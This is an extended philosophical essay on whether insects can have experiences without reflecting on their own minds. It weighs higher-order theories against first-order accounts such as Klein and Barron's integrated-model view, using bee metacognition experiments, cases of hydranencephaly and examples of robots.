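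The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed a theory that requires much less. The visual areas of the brain can be active because a person sees a dog, because they imagine one, or because of random noise, and the rest of the brain has to treat these cases differently. Lau calls the process that tells them apart perceptual reality monitoring. On his view, a perception becomes conscious when this process classifies the sensory activity as a reliable sign of what is there now. A creature could do this without any concept of a mind. Bees do something loosely similar when they cancel out the sensory effects of their own movements. But this separates what they caused from what they didn't, rather than what they see from what they imagine, so it is unclear whether it should count as reality monitoring in Lau's sense.

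Lau and several other higher-order theorists think that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is mainly responsible for higher-order representation in humans. In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions in which people discriminated images equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing them. The difference in reports correlated with activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. This is some of the best evidence for a higher-order theory. Without it, signal strength might explain the whole difference between conscious and unconscious perceptions, since Rosenthal himself notes that unconscious ones are usually weaker. But the prefrontal activity might have more to do with reporting an experience than with having one. People with extensive prefrontal damage, including lobotomy patients, still see colours and shapes, and people absorbed in a film show little prefrontal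 activity. Rocco Gennaro defends a higher-order theory but thinks that other areas of the brain can produce the necessary thoughts.

Insects do not have a prefrontal cortex. This alone does not rule out experience in insects, since a different structure could serve the same function, but researchers would have to find it.

### Infants and other animals

A newborn baby presumably has no concept of experience. If experience requires that concept, newborns feel nothing when a nurse pricks their heels, and most people would reject the theory rather than accept this. Higher-order theorists can reply that our confidence that babies feel pain is only an intuition, and that babies, like bees, can't report their experiences. But many of them have instead argued that the thoughts experience requires are simple enough for babies and many animals to have.

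Gennaro has tried several times to explain how. He first suggested that an animal could think "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" referred to its experiences of red and green. But it is unclear why the thought would be about the experiences and not just the colours. He later proposed that animals have a basic concept of seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this too. An animal can have a concept of seeing that means only that someone's eyes point towards a thing, but then it isn't a concept of a mental state. A concept of a mental state would be harder to attribute to most animals.

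Gennaro's more recent case relies on experiments. Scrub jays that hide food in view of another bird come back alone and move it, which suggests that they represent what the other bird saw. Other animals seem to remember particular events in their own past. Gennaro (2016), in *Unconscious higher-order thoughts (HOTs) as pre-reflective self-awareness?*, concludes that many animals probably have a kind of self-awareness that falls short of reflection. Carruthers thinks one can almost always explain such experiments without supposing that the animal represents mental states. A jay might have learned only that food tends to disappear after another bird looks towards it.

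Robert Van Gulick goes further and suggests that the higher-order representation can be implicit in how an experience affects an animal's other states and its behaviour. But then a fly that drinks implicitly represents its own thirst, and it is hard to find a creature that has mental states but doesn't meet the requirement for higher-order representation.

Jonathan Birch calls the general problem the "dilemma of demandingness", which Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos discuss in *HOTT and heavy* (2024). If animals have to meet every condition a theory derives from adult humans, hardly any will qualify as conscious. If the theorist relaxes the conditions, the human evidence does not show how far to relax them. The dilemma is especially awkward for anyone who wants to use a higher-order theory to exclude insects, because they need a standard that babies meet and bees do not, and an independent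 reason for adopting it.

Carruthers eventually stopped defending higher-order theories. In 2017 he argued for a first-order theory, and in his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* he argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. On this view, a human experience is a perception that the brain broadcasts to many systems at once, including those for memory, reasoning and report. Other animals have only some of these systems, and their brains share information among them to differing extents. Yet we think of experience as either present or absent. Carruthers argues that we get the concept of experience from our own case, and that nothing in it determines how similar to ours an animal's mind must be for the concept to apply. If he is right, once we know how information moves around a bee's brain, there is nothing further to discover about whether the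 bee has experiences.

This resembles Sloman's view of the fly, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a bee's pain would be a fact about the bee, regardless of how humans acquired their concepts. It's also not obvious why the argument would apply only to animals. A newborn's brain differs from an adult's in many of the same respects, but few people would accept that there is no fact about whether a newborn is in pain.

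### The inner listener

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence, makes an informal version of the argument. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and computer programs, quotes it on his website Reducing Suffering. Yudkowsky suggests that a pig grunting with satisfaction lacks most of the self-reflection that would make there be "someone to experience that pleasure", so it does not have a simpler form of human pleasure. He compares the pig to a small neural network, a program that learns from its errors by adjusting numerical weights. We don't expect the network to feel pain when its weights change, because we don't imagine anyone inside to feel it. With the pig, Yudkowsky thinks, we imagine an "inner listener" without noticing. He says that a listener probably requires reflection and a large frontal cortex, though he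 admits that he is using naive language because he has nothing better.

Yudkowsky may be right about how people think about pigs. Carruthers has similarly suggested that when we imagine an animal's experience, our own mental images are conscious, so we assume that what we are imagining is conscious too. But this only undermines one reason for thinking that pigs have experiences, and doesn't give a reason to think that they lack them.

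The comparison with the network is also a poor test of whether reflection is the important difference. A small network that makes an error lacks reflection, but it also has no body, no goals and no integrated model of its surroundings. Any of these absences might explain why it seems absurd to say that the network is in pain. A pig has a body, goals and such a model, so we can learn little from the comparison about a creature that lacks only reflection.

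Tomasik (2014) also quotes Yudkowsky's more radical speculation that humans might be conscious only while they are wondering whether they are conscious. This goes far beyond Rosenthal's theory, in which unconscious thoughts about our own states accompany our experiences all day. If the speculation were true, a climber absorbed in a difficult route would feel nothing until she stopped to wonder whether she was conscious. Introspection can neither support nor refute it because of the refrigerator-light problem.

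### Thoughts about rocks and thoughts about nothing

Even if premise 1 is true and every conscious state is one that its owner represents, we might still wonder why representing a state should make it feel like anything. Noticing a rock does not make the rock conscious, and Alvin Goldman and others have asked why noticing a perception of the rock should make the perception conscious.

William Lycan answered that perceptions are mental states and rocks aren't, so only perceptions can become conscious. This is true, but it doesn't explain how they become conscious. Gennaro's answer explains a little more. He thinks that a perception and the thought about it combine into a single complex state, which a rock can't be part of because the state is mental. The thought then does more than refer to the perception, because concepts in the combined state shape what the person perceives. Still, neither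 part is conscious alone, and Gennaro has to explain why the combination is. First-order theorists have to answer much the same question about whatever they think makes a perception conscious, so the rock objection favours them less than it may seem to.

Higher-order theories have a more specific problem with thoughts that have no target. If I can represent myself as being in a state, I can presumably do so when I am not in it. Rosenthal gives the example of dental patients who, frightened by the noise and vibration of the drill, say that it hurts even though the nerves in the tooth are dead. He concludes that they consciously experience pain because they think they are in pain, even though the pain is missing. But the fear might have caused a real pain, or a vivid image of one, and then the thought would have had a target.

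Ned Block objects that although pain is awful, there is no reason to expect a mere thought about pain to be awful too. Rosenthal and others reply that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears, so seeming to oneself to be in pain is enough. Berger and Brown, in *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, similarly reject the assumption that consciousness is a feature of mental states that actually exist. Gennaro disagrees, partly because he thinks the theory was meant to explain how an existing state becomes conscious. If the thought were enough without the state, the state would play no role.

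Block's objection also matters for insects. If the underlying state makes pain awful, and not the thought about it, a creature without reflection might still have what makes pain awful. A higher-order theorist can agree that the state supplies the awfulness and still insist that nobody feels it until they represent themselves as being in that state. So the objection makes it harder to say that reflection creates suffering, but it leaves open whether suffering can occur without reflection.

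### Whether bees know when they are unsure

Premise 3 is partly an empirical claim, and the best-known test of it in an insect is a honeybee experiment that Clint Perry and Andrew Barron published in 2013. Perry describes it in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*. A bee flew into a chamber where a target above a black bar held sugar solution and a target below the bar held a bitter liquid. Once the bees had learned this, Perry and Barron made some trials harder by moving the targets closer to the bar. On some trials the bee could leave for a second chamber without choosing, and on others it had to choose.

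The bees left more often when the targets were close to the bar. They also picked the right target more often when they were free to leave than when they had to choose, as would be expected if they were skipping trials when unsure. Monkeys and rats behave similarly in such tests, and researchers often treat this behavior as evidence of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge.

Perry himself suggests that the bees might instead have learned that the bitter liquid is more likely when the targets are close to the bar, and that leaving avoids it. They would then be responding to what they see rather than to their own uncertainty. He points out that this explanation is not clearly simpler, since the bees would still have to distinguish hard trials from easy ones, and computing uncertainty might be no more difficult for their brains.

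A third possibility requires even less. Suppose the bee's visual system produces a single number, positive when the scene favours the left target and negative when it favours the right. Because vision is noisy, the number varies with a standard deviation of 1 around its true value, which is 2 on an easy trial and 1 on a hard one. The bee goes left if the number is above 1, goes right if it is below −1 and otherwise leaves. It would leave on about 48% of hard trials and 16% of easy ones. On hard trials it would be right about 84% of the time when it could not leave and 96% of the time when it could leave but stayed. This rule for responding to weak signals reproduces both of Perry and Barron's main results, and the bee can follow it without representing the signal as weak or itself as unsure.

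Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, reaches a similar point with an evolutionary simulation. Each simulated animal repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a task that yields R if the animal succeeds. The animal estimates its chance of success by drawing a number from a normal distribution centred on the true chance, with a standard deviation of 1 − M, where M is its level of metacognition. It then adds a fixed bias and attempts the task if the result multiplied by R is greater than 1. With no bias and a reward of 2, for example, it attempts the task whenever its estimate is above one half. High levels of metacognition evolved when the difficulty varied a lot from one attempt to the next, and also when the task was usually hard but had a high reward.

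In this model, metacognition is just a more accurate estimate. Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if the animals estimated the size of the reward instead of their chance of getting it, and nobody would call that metacognition. Some critics of these experiments similarly argue that an animal can do as well as possible in them without consciously representing its confidence.

The bee results also come from very few animals. Fragments of Truth's *To Bee Or Not To Bee* (2013) criticizes the published study for using only ten bees, some of which behaved very differently from others. *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (Perry and Barron, 2012), an earlier conference report by the study's researchers, suggests how selective such experiments can be. In the version it describes, 23 of 33 trained bees learned the task, ten learned to use the exit and kept returning, and four went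 on to use the exit in a new task. Those four took longer to leave on harder trials. Avoidance of one particular scene would not easily explain the transfer to a new task, but a general rule about weak signals would.

Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, cast doubt on whether bees use the concepts "above" and "below" in tasks of this kind. They filmed bees inspecting the parts of a pattern one after another with stereotyped movements, which turned the task into a simple discrimination. They did not study opting out, but if bees solve the basic task without the concepts a person would use, it is easier to believe that they can skip the hard trials without any concept of being unsure.

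So the experiment does not refute premise 3. But it shows that bees respond adaptively to something that varies with difficulty, which a theorist with a low enough standard might count as self-monitoring.

### How much self-monitoring is enough

Tomasik argues that any such standard will be arbitrary, because self-monitoring comes in degrees and trivial software has some of it. He mentions a short program that prints the question "Does it feel like something to see red?" and answers it using a simple function that inspects the program's own state. Hardly anyone thinks this program is conscious. But if we simplified a human brain's self-reflection one step at a time until only the program was left, no single step would seem to be the one that ended experience. Tomasik even suggests that whenever one event influences another, we could call the second a higher-order thought about the first.

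That last suggestion stretches the idea too far. Smoke carries information about a fire, but it doesn't represent itself as being on fire, and Sloman's requirement that a system describe its own processing in general terms would exclude most feedback loops. Higher-order theorists also add conditions, such as Rosenthal's rule that the higher-order thought can't come from conscious inference. When Tomasik asks whether a fish would become conscious if a scientist watched its brain activity on a scanner, these theorists can answer that the representation has to belong to the fish. Van Gulick's worry about these conditions is harder to dismiss. They may sort the cases correctly, but the theory was supposed to explain experience by one state's representing another, and it doesn't explain why how the representation arises should determine whether anything is felt.

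If Tomasik is right that reflection is a matter of degree, a higher-order theorist could accept that experience is too. A bee that monitored its own signals only slightly would then have slight experience, and the argument would no longer show that the bee has no experience.

The best defence of a higher-order condition may be that we need one to avoid counting every brain state as conscious. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown, who have applied a higher-order theory to emotions such as fear, have argued this way. A person's brain constantly registers blood pressure and adjusts the heart rate in response. It represents the state of the body and uses that representation to control the body, but the person doesn't feel this happening. If representing the world or the body were enough for experience, this would be an experience. Something has to distinguish it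 from a toothache, and the obvious difference is that the person is aware of the toothache.

This is a good argument against the view that any representation is enough, but few first-order theorists hold that view. Most add a condition, such as that the representation must be detailed and available to guide decisions. Signals about blood pressure fail that condition too. To show that a higher-order condition is necessary, LeDoux and Brown would need a case that meets the best first-order conditions but is still clearly unconscious. Such a case is hard to establish when the only test is the person's report.

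One could also accept the conclusion that LeDoux and Brown regard as absurd, and Tomasik more or less does. He asks where in the brain the judgment "I'm afraid" occurs, and finds candidates at every level. A subsystem that detects danger and alerts the rest of the brain makes a judgment of sorts, and he suggests that a single nociceptive neuron does too. Since he finds no principled place to draw a line, he is inclined to give all such processes some weight. But he doesn't think that consciousness is an objective property, so for him this is largely a decision about what to care about. Someone who does think so would need more than a gradual series to conclude that the simplest processes are slightly conscious. A single water molecule isn't slightly liquid, even though there is no sharp point at which a growing cluster of molecules becomes a liquid.

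In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists higher-order theories and integrated information theory as probably the best-known rivals to global workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of information across the brain. He describes awareness of one's own experience as only "possibly essential" to consciousness, and argues that we cannot determine whether it is essential by introspection or by analysing the concept. Two prominent defenders of higher-order theories have changed their minds. Carruthers now holds a first-order theory, and Lycan came to think that attention to a state is enough to make it conscious and that attention need not involve representing the state. Researchers with opposing theories have also begun to agree on experiments in advance to try to settle whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary for consciousness.

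Rosenthal still defends premises 1 and 2, but he does not use them to dismiss animal consciousness. He thinks his theory can help identify which kinds of mental state are likely to be conscious in other species. He has also proposed an experimental strategy for showing that some animals have conscious states, based on the finding that people can detect a change without being aware of it.

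## The argument that experience needs only a model of the world

First-order theorists think that a flower can look like something to a bee without the bee representing its own seeing, as long as the bee represents the flower in the right way. They have to specify that way, because brains also represent blood pressure and much else that nobody feels. Their answers set very different standards, and a creature that only reacts would easily meet some and fail others.

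### Belief, feedback and broadcasting

In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Michael Tye argued that an experience is sensory output that stands ready to affect what the creature believes and wants. He called the content of such output "poised". The output doesn't have to change any belief, and the creature doesn't need a concept for what it perceives, so a person can experience a shade of green that they couldn't name or pick out again. Signals about blood pressure aren't experiences on this view because they don't stand ready to affect beliefs or desires.

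On Tye's theory, whether a purely reactive creature can have experiences depends on what counts as a belief. Suppose an ant remembers where it found a dead beetle. It goes back when it is hungry, ignores the place when it has eaten, and avoids it after a spider attacks it there. The same memory combines with different needs to produce different behaviour, as beliefs do in people, but the ant doesn't have to imagine two routes and compare them. If that is enough for belief, a purely reactive creature can have experiences. A creature made only of separate circuits, each connecting one sensor to one muscle, could not, because it would have no beliefs for its perceptions to affect.

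Tye (2016) accepts in *Are insects sentient?* that some kinds of reflection would be good evidence of experience. For example, an animal that used a false appearance to deceive another would seem to grasp how things appear and not just how they are. But he thinks an animal that fails such tests may still have experiences. He says a one-year-old child can surely feel pain without being able to think of its state as painful.

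The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's condition for experience is feedback between visual areas. When a picture appears, activity sweeps forward from the eyes through these areas in about a tenth of a second, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme thinks the forward sweep is unconscious and that experience begins when activity circulates among the visual areas, even if it never reaches the frontal areas that people use to report what they see. Part of his evidence is that masking, in which a second image hides an earlier one, seems to disrupt the feedback but leave the forward sweep intact.

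Insect brains have feedback connections too. In *Insect consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron describe some that run from the areas that combine the senses back to the areas that first process smells and images. A creature can have such loops without comparing possible actions, so purely reactive creatures could pass Lamme's test. The test may be too easy to pass, since even the retina has feedback loops, and few people think a retina has experiences of its own. The masking experiments also connect feedback only with what people report, so Lamme needs a further argument to conclude that feedback comes with experience even when people cannot report it.

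Global workspace theorists set a higher standard. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes compete for access to a shared workspace, and that information becomes conscious when it gains access and the workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Some purely reactive creatures might have a workspace if the broadcast only has to reach whatever systems they have, such as those for steering, feeding and memory, but none do if it has to reach systems for planning and verbal report. Sloman's alarm mechanism looks a little like a workspace because it can reach the whole system, but it sends out a command to freeze or flee, not a description of the danger that other systems could use for different purposes.

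Birch (2022) notes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that recent versions of the theory place the human workspace in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which insects lack. Klein and Barron at first assumed that the theory required more sophistication than insects have. A commentary by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan persuaded them that the theory might have more in common with their own view than they had thought.

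### A model of the moving animal

Klein and Barron's own condition is that the brain must build an integrated model of the animal in its surroundings. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, summarise and extend an argument from a paper they had published earlier that year. It has three premises:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and the structures connected to it are enough for a basic capacity for experience.
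2. They are enough because they model the animal as it moves through its surroundings, from the animal's own point of view and in light of its current needs.
3. Insect brains do the same job.

Klein and Barron conclude that insects have the capacity for experience. They explicitly exclude reflection from their account because they think "it is possible to simply be aware, with no further reflection". They also distinguish the capacity for experience from what a creature experiences at a given moment. For example, someone who loses their sight loses a whole category of experiences but still has others.

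The first two premises come from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. The roof of the midbrain, called the superior colliculus in mammals, sits at the top of the brainstem. It receives information from vision, hearing and touch in the form of maps, which are only useful if the brain can align them. Suppose a person hears a twig snap 30 degrees to the right of their nose while their eyes are turned 10 degrees to the right. To look at the source, they need to turn their eyes another 20 degrees, so the brain has to combine the direction of the sound with the position of the eyes. It also has to work out whether an image has moved because the world moved or because the eyes did. The brain could solve these problems separately for each sense, but Merker argues that it is more efficient to solve them once, in a shared model.

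Nearby structures supply the rest of what the animal needs to decide what to do. The hypothalamus tracks needs such as hunger and thirst, and the basal ganglia let possible actions compete until one gains control of the body. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker describes the ideal arrangement as a decision-making centre inside a map of the body, which is inside a map of the world. He thinks that if all three share the same coordinates, the result is the ordinary first-person perspective of facing a world from inside a body.

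Someone could accept all of this neuroscience and still doubt that it explains experience. Tye points out that the functions Merker describes might accompany experience in creatures like us but occur without it in creatures with different brains. Klein and Barron admit that they have no solution to this general problem and expect science to dissolve it eventually. Their more immediate task is to show that the midbrain is enough for experience even in humans.

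### Life without a cortex

People can lose large parts of the cortex and still be conscious. Klein and Barron argue that the capacity for experience does not reliably depend on any part of the cortex, whereas fairly limited damage to the midbrain can abolish consciousness. Many general anaesthetics also act mainly below the cortex, and renewed activity in that region predicts when people will wake up.

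The philosopher Christopher Hill (2016) objects in *Insects* that most of this evidence shows only that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness. Interfering with the midbrain could suspend consciousness even if the midbrain can't produce it alone, just as unplugging a television makes the picture disappear even though a plug can't show a film by itself. To show that the midbrain is sufficient, Merker needs cases of experience in people or animals with little or no working cortex.

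Merker's main cases are children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres would normally be. He spent a week with five of these children and their families, and described his observations in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). Doctors often expect such children to be permanently unresponsive, but Merker reported that some of them smile, laugh, turn towards things, learn and recognise familiar people. He argues that they are thought to be unresponsive partly because they receive poor care, and that with good care they can live for years or even decades.

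The neurobiologist Brian Key replies that most of these children still have some cortex, and that the responsive ones may have more working cortex than the others. Merker answers that surviving tissue may not work at all. Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, takes seriously the possibility that some of the children have experiences, but doubts that informal observation can establish that a particular child has no working cortex. Brain recordings could help test Key's explanation, which would become much less plausible if the most responsive children had no more cortical activity than the others.

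Researchers can be surer which brain tissue is missing in animals, because they removed it themselves. In 1994 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that rats whose cortex they had removed soon after birth still wrestled playfully, although they pinned each other less often. In 1966 James Sprague found that cats with extensive damage to the visual cortex on one side ignored objects on the opposite side. When he then damaged the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, in the other half of the brain, the cats began to turn towards those objects again. The usual explanation is that the loss of cortex had left the colliculus on that side inhibited by the other one. So an animal that stops responding after cortical damage may have a midbrain that could still produce the response.

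These experiments show that complex behaviour doesn't require a cortex. But it is about as hard to establish whether a rat without a cortex enjoys wrestling as whether a bee enjoys sugar. The children are better evidence in one respect, because as humans they are more like the people whose reports we rely on, but we are much less certain what remains of their brains.

### What the human cases establish

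Allen-Hermanson finds that many of the studies Klein and Barron cite give the cortex a role in consciousness. In one, researchers studied people waking from anaesthesia and concluded that "minimal cortical activity is necessary" for a conscious state to emerge. In another, a patient with extensive damage to several areas on both sides of the cortex remained aware of himself, but the researchers acknowledged that the surviving cortex might explain this. In a third, interference with the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain, made a patient unresponsive to the outside world, but the patient reportedly entered a dreamlike state. Dreams are experiences, so this case counts less against Klein and Barron than it would if the patient had lost consciousness.

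Klein and Barron reply that the anaesthesia study found very little cortical activity outside the anterior cingulate cortex, and that consciousness returned before most of the cortex had recovered. Damage to one side of that area usually disturbs people's emotions but leaves them conscious. People with damage to both sides may stop moving and speaking, but Klein and Barron think there is substantial evidence that they are still conscious.

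This is a good reply to anyone who thinks experience depends on the anterior cingulate cortex. But it does not show that people can do without the cortex altogether, because different parts of the cortex might be able to take over from one another.

Klein and Barron also say their argument doesn't require human experience to survive the loss of the whole cortex, although they cautiously think it can. Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who mostly support them, suggest that the cortex took over some of the midbrain's functions as mammals evolved. If so, a person might need a cortex for experience even though a fish does not. The human evidence would then no longer threaten the conclusion about insects, but it would also support that conclusion much less. Klein and Barron would have to rely more on Merker's account of what the midbrain does, and less on patients who seem to be conscious because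 of it.

Hill also thinks that the children's behaviour is too primitive to be evidence of experience. Merker mentions that they turn towards objects and follow them with their eyes, but people with blindsight can do this with objects they say they cannot see. Smiling may be an unconscious way of getting parents to provide care, and Hill would say the same of ordinary infants. He adds that people readily attribute emotions. Viewers of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel find it hard not to see feelings in two triangles and a circle that move about like living things.

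Klein and Barron suspect that critics such as Hill are relying on Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. They object that using the canon here assumes experience is a higher process, which they dispute. They are right that the canon can't settle the matter, but Hill's argument from blindsight doesn't need it. He can argue that following an object with the eyes is weak evidence of experience because it sometimes happens without experience. Following an object would also be weak evidence that experience is absent, as the case of infants suggests.

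Blindsight may be a stronger objection to the second premise than to the first. A blindsight patient's midbrain still receives signals from the blind area of the visual field, and probably uses them to represent where things are. If being in the midbrain's model were enough for something to be experienced, the patient should experience objects there. Klein and Barron answer that the cortex shapes what people experience, and that damaging it can remove visual contents without removing the capacity for experience. This is consistent, but it means that something can be in the patient's model without being experienced. We would need to know why the same is not true of everything in an insect's model.

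Allen-Hermanson has suggested elsewhere that bees are "natural zombies", which respond to the world much as blindsight patients respond to objects in their blind areas, but he worried that the comparison relied too heavily on superficial behaviour. If Klein and Barron are right that insect brains work like the vertebrate midbrain, he says, they may have supplied the missing support for it. Their opponents can therefore accept the third premise and reach the opposite conclusion. One could reply that blindsight patients may experience the objects but be unable to report it, but that would make it harder to use patients' reports as evidence in the other direction.

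### Whether the brain has to watch itself

In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, Key (2016) rejects the first premise. He thinks midbrain processing is unconscious, and that experience requires a second network of neurons to monitor the network that represents the world. In computer simulations, such networks have learned to use another network's internal states to predict whether its answers will be right. He also proposes that only summaries of sensory information can enter working memory, because the raw information would overwhelm it.

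Klein and Barron answer that the observing network is suspiciously like a brain within the brain. If Key means only that some neurons summarise the activity of others, or send signals back to them, insects qualify, because neurons in the areas that process smell and vision produce statistical summaries that help the insect recognise things. If he means something more demanding, he has to say what it is and why experience requires it.

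In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue that the brain becomes aware of its own processing by predicting it, using a hierarchy of models. This gives researchers a more specific mechanism to look for than a general appeal to self-observation does. But the proposal is a version of the higher-order requirement, so it must also explain why representing a perception would make that perception felt. A first-order theorist can agree that such a system would help a brain learn and still deny that experience depends on it.

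### A compass and a memory

In 2007 Merker himself doubted that insects had the right kind of brain. He relied on a theory that an insect's head mainly collects sensory information, while local centres along the body control its actions. Klein and Barron call this view outdated, partly because certain wasps can stop a cockroach from starting to walk on its own by injecting venom into its brain, close to a region called the central complex, although its legs still work. In 2016 Merker welcomed the correction and said that Klein and Barron had made insects plausible candidates for a first-person perspective.

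The central complex works partly as a compass. In fruit flies, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, so its position indicates which way the fly is facing. The activity can track the fly's turns for a while in the dark. The central complex also uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky, the movement of objects, and information about touch and body position.

An insect can keep track of where it started if it can measure direction and distance. An ant that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north is 5 metres from its nest, which lies about 37 degrees west of due south. If a gust of wind then blows it another metre east, the nest is about 5.7 metres away and 45 degrees west of due south. An ant that recorded only its own steps would head for the wrong place, but ants can compensate for being blown off course. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron,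 2025) takes this as evidence that ants represent the world from where they are, without necessarily having any notion of self.

The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures on either side of the central complex, store what the insect has learned about the value of things. Chemical signals related to hunger change their output, so that a smell associated with food attracts a fly only if the fly is hungry. The mushroom bodies can then influence the central complex, which steers the fly towards the smell or away from it. Klein and Barron think the two regions together combine a sense of place with memories and needs, as the midbrain and nearby structures do in vertebrates.

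A honeybee does all this with fewer than a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, argues that dismissing this difference may be premature. If experience required extra neurons, they would be a proportionately greater burden for an insect, so natural selection might not favour them. Merker replies, in effect, that experience may depend on an arrangement of neurons that works at any size, much as the same mechanism copies both short and long strands of DNA. He cites an estimate that a person's black-and-white view through one eye contains only about 164,000 pixels' worth of detail. This makes a small conscious brain easier to imagine, but doesn't show that bees have the right arrangement.

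It is also uncertain how well integrated the insect's model is. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, finds little evidence that the mushroom bodies and central complex form a coordinated network for pain, and describes them as processing damage signals largely in parallel. Klein and Barron later gave more weight to the connections between these regions, but connections that help a fly steer towards food may not integrate everything it would need to feel pain.

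Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, question whether insects need an integrated spatial model to navigate. An ant might have one mechanism that pulls it towards home and another that pulls it towards familiar views, and follow the stronger pull. Klein and Barron could count this as integration, because they say the model need not be a stored map and can be the way the brain combines information from moment to moment. But if they require so little of a model, they have to explain why many machines would not have one too.

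### Why a robot might not pass

Adamo thinks Klein and Barron define experience so broadly that some modern robots might have it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can combine signals from a laser, a bumper and its wheels to build a map of a flat, track its position on the map, and return to its charger when the battery is low. It seems to have a model of itself among its surroundings, and its battery level affects what it does.

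In 2016 Klein and Barron said that, as far as they knew, no existing machine had the required kind of integration. Their 2025 theory includes a more detailed reply. They now say that experience depends on a particular way of transforming information about the world, the body and past rewards into a common form, and they call the system that does this a phenomenal interface. A vacuum cleaner may solve similar problems in a different way, in which case it would lack a phenomenal interface even if a general description of it sounded similar. They also note that many artificial learning systems send information mainly in one direction, whereas the brain circuits they have in mind contain many loops.

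This reply is hard to test, because Klein and Barron say the transformation is still unknown. If they describe it in too much detail, a bee and a person will no longer share it, and if they describe it too loosely, the vacuum cleaner might share it too. Until someone specifies it, we can't confidently use it to exclude the vacuum cleaner or include the bee. Klein and Barron accept that whether any machine has a phenomenal interface is an open question.

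### The animals that the argument excludes

Klein and Barron think that plants and some animals do not have experiences. They exclude box jellyfish, which hunt using eyes with lenses, because each sense organ separately influences the nearby muscles and nothing combines the information. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a central nervous system, but they exclude it because it has no senses that would let it represent where things are. A hungry worm speeds up and wanders at random, while a hungry ant can return to a place where it once found food.

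Klein and Barron exclude all of these because they lack an integrated model of their surroundings, and exclude none of them merely for lacking thoughts about its own mind. If the argument succeeds, it therefore supports experience without reflection. It does not support the idea that a creature that only turns signals into movements could have experiences, and Klein and Barron write that creatures with experience "do more than merely react".

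Klein and Barron do not clearly separate having a model from planning. They mention that the worm shows no sign of planning, but they exclude it because it can't relate things to one another in space. On the 2016 version of the argument, a creature could apparently have a good model, use it only to trigger responses, and still have experiences. It would be purely reactive in Sloman's sense but not in Klein and Barron's.

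The 2025 version makes this less clear, because the phenomenal interface estimates the value of each available action. It makes a separate estimate for each of the animal's needs. A single weighted score might not be enough. For example, suppose a bee can make a trip that would bring back 10 units of nectar, one that would bring back 10 units of pollen, or one that would bring back 4 of each. If it gives nectar a weight of *w* and pollen a weight of 1 − *w*, the trips score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the bee would never choose the mixed trip, even if the colony would starve without both foods.

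A bee that estimates these quantities for each trip might choose between trips without representing what would happen on each one. It might have learned the values from past trips, and they might work like the signals in a fly torn between feeding and escape. Klein and Barron place the choice itself after the stage they associate with experience. Their theory therefore requires a creature to value its options in some way, but it probably doesn't require the "what if" reasoning that Sloman describes.

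Termites are a difficult case. They belong to the same insect group as cockroaches, and the central complex has much the same basic plan across insects, so termites very probably have one. But most termite workers are blind, and Klein and Barron's argument relies heavily on insects that navigate by sight, although they stress that blind people are conscious and that touch can provide information about space. If a termite uses touch and its own movements to keep track of where it is, as the tunnelling experiments suggest, it may have a model that meets their condition. If it follows only the driest spot and the nearest scent, the argument gives no reason to think it feels anything.

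### The claim that experience without access is common

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica go further than Klein and Barron in *Why is anything conscious?* (2024). They claim that experience without access is probably common in nature, and that access without experience is implausible. They start from the fact that living bodies are attracted to some physical states and repelled by others. In their view, organisms first sort the world into good and bad, and only later build neutral properties such as redness from those reactions.

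They support this with a theorem about learning. Many policies, or ways of behaving, may fit what an organism has encountered so far. Their ideal learner chooses the policy that leaves open the most further commitments, because that policy is the most likely to work in new situations. They prove that, under their assumptions, such a learner has to represent what is good or bad for it before it represents neutral properties.

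A creature has a first-order self if it distinguishes the changes it causes from similar changes that it only observes. It has a second-order self if it can also predict how another creature represents it, as a mouse would if it realised that a cat thought the mouse was behind the log. Bennett and colleagues argue that a first-order self is enough for experience, but that access requires both, because a creature with access must be able to communicate meaning. Since many more animals probably have a first-order self than a second-order one, many would have experience without access.

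The theorem alone cannot establish the most important step, from a first-order self to experience. Some factory robots stop when they bump into a person, which they detect by comparing the force their own movement should produce with the force they measure. They therefore distinguish what they caused from what they didn't. We could also program such a robot to avoid collisions and learn which movements lead to them. It would then be "repelled" by collisions in a functional sense, but that doesn't make collisions unpleasant for it. Bennett and colleagues could reply that the robot is not alive and does not have to keep itself in existence. They would then need to show why being alive turns repulsion into a bad feeling, because a learning rule could favour the same policies in living and non-living systems.

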